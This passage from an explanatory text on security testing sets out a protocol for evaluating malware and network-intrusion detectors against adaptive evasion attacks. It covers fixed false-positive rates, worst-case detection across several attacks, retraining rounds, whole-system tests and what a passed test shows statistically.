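Li and colleagues dealt with this by attacking only malware that all nine versions of their detector had caught before it was altered. This made the comparison fair but left between 54 and 541 files per test. The detectors also recognised these files most confidently, so the attacks might succeed more often on malware in general.

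### A test protocol

A team can avoid most of these mistakes by agreeing on the procedure before anyone sees the results:

1. Fix the false positive rate on recent benign data that the detector did not train on, and use the same rate for every detector. The company's target of 0.01% would produce about 100 false alerts in a million benign flows, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. In 10,000 flows it would produce only one.
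2. Give the testers the detector's code, features, parameters and training data, and time to design an attack against the defence. Then repeat the test without this information to measure how much secrecy adds.
3. Use several kinds of attack, including a GAN, a gradient or genetic search, and simple tricks that a person might try. Keep at least one kind of generator out of the detector's training.
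4. Run each attack at several strengths and with several query budgets, such as 0, 100, 1,000 and 100,000 verdicts. Include a budget of zero even if outsiders can query the detector, because some attacks need no verdicts.
5. Run the original and altered attacks on isolated machines with no route to the internet or the company's network, and compare their effects. Count an evasion only if the altered attack still does its harm.
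6. Let both sides retrain for at least three rounds, and finish with the attacker's move. Record how many verdicts and how much time each side needs per round.
7. Test the whole system, including the people who respond to its alerts.
8. Report the number of files or flows at every stage, so that readers can calculate the success rate either way.

Using several attacks matters because none is best everywhere. Sheatsley and colleagues broke known gradient attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks. They tried these on seven datasets, including two of network traffic and one each of malware and phishing pages, and no attack was the most effective in every setting. They suggest judging a model by the worst result at each attack strength. If *D*<sub>a</sub>(*b*) is the detection rate under attack *a* at strength *b*, the worst-case curve is

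$$D_{\text{worst}}(b)=\min_a D_a(b).$$

Detection rates measured against one attack at a time can be too optimistic, because a real attacker can choose a different method for each file. If two attacks each evade the detector with 40% of files, but never the same ones, the detection rate is 60% under either attack alone and only 20% against someone who tries both. The team should therefore also report the share of files for which at least one attack succeeded.

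Retraining both the attacker and the detector is still unusual. Studies of malware that adapts automatically typically attack a single detector that is never retrained, according to *Whetstones* (2026). When both sides are retrained, the number of verdicts the attacker needs in each round can be more informative than the final success rate. If an attacker wins every round but needs 500 verdicts in the first and 50,000 in the third, retraining is making evasion harder, whereas a number that stays at 500 means retraining is achieving little.

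Testing the whole system can show that two checks protect less than they seem to. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio and colleagues simulated a system that combined scores from a face check and a fingerprint check. At a setting where it would normally accept one impostor in 1,000, it accepted about 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the real user's face and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the user's fingerprint. Fooling one check could be enough, although designers of such systems commonly assumed that an attacker had to fool both. Real copies would probably be less convincing than the simulated ones.

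The company could test its NIDS by building a copy of its network with invented customer records and running altered malware on a billing laptop in that copy. The useful measurements are how many records the malware copies and how long an analyst takes to stop it. The company had calculated that a thief could copy at most 2,800 records in two weeks. A test might reveal that exports bypass the daily limit, or that nobody reads the decoy alerts at weekends.

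### What a pass means

If the detector catches all 300 altered attacks from one generator, and the attempts are independent and representative, the testers can be 95% confident that this generator succeeds less than about 1% of the time. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of evading the detector at least once.

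The 1% limit applies only to the generator, attack strength and detector version tested. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. That requires a proof, such as the one for monotone detectors.

A test that the detector fails can still help the company decide what to do. If every successful attack in the test needed at least 5,000 verdicts, the company can work out how long its query limits would delay an attacker and whether it would notice the attempts in that time. It should repeat the test whenever it retrains the detector, changes the features or moves the threshold.
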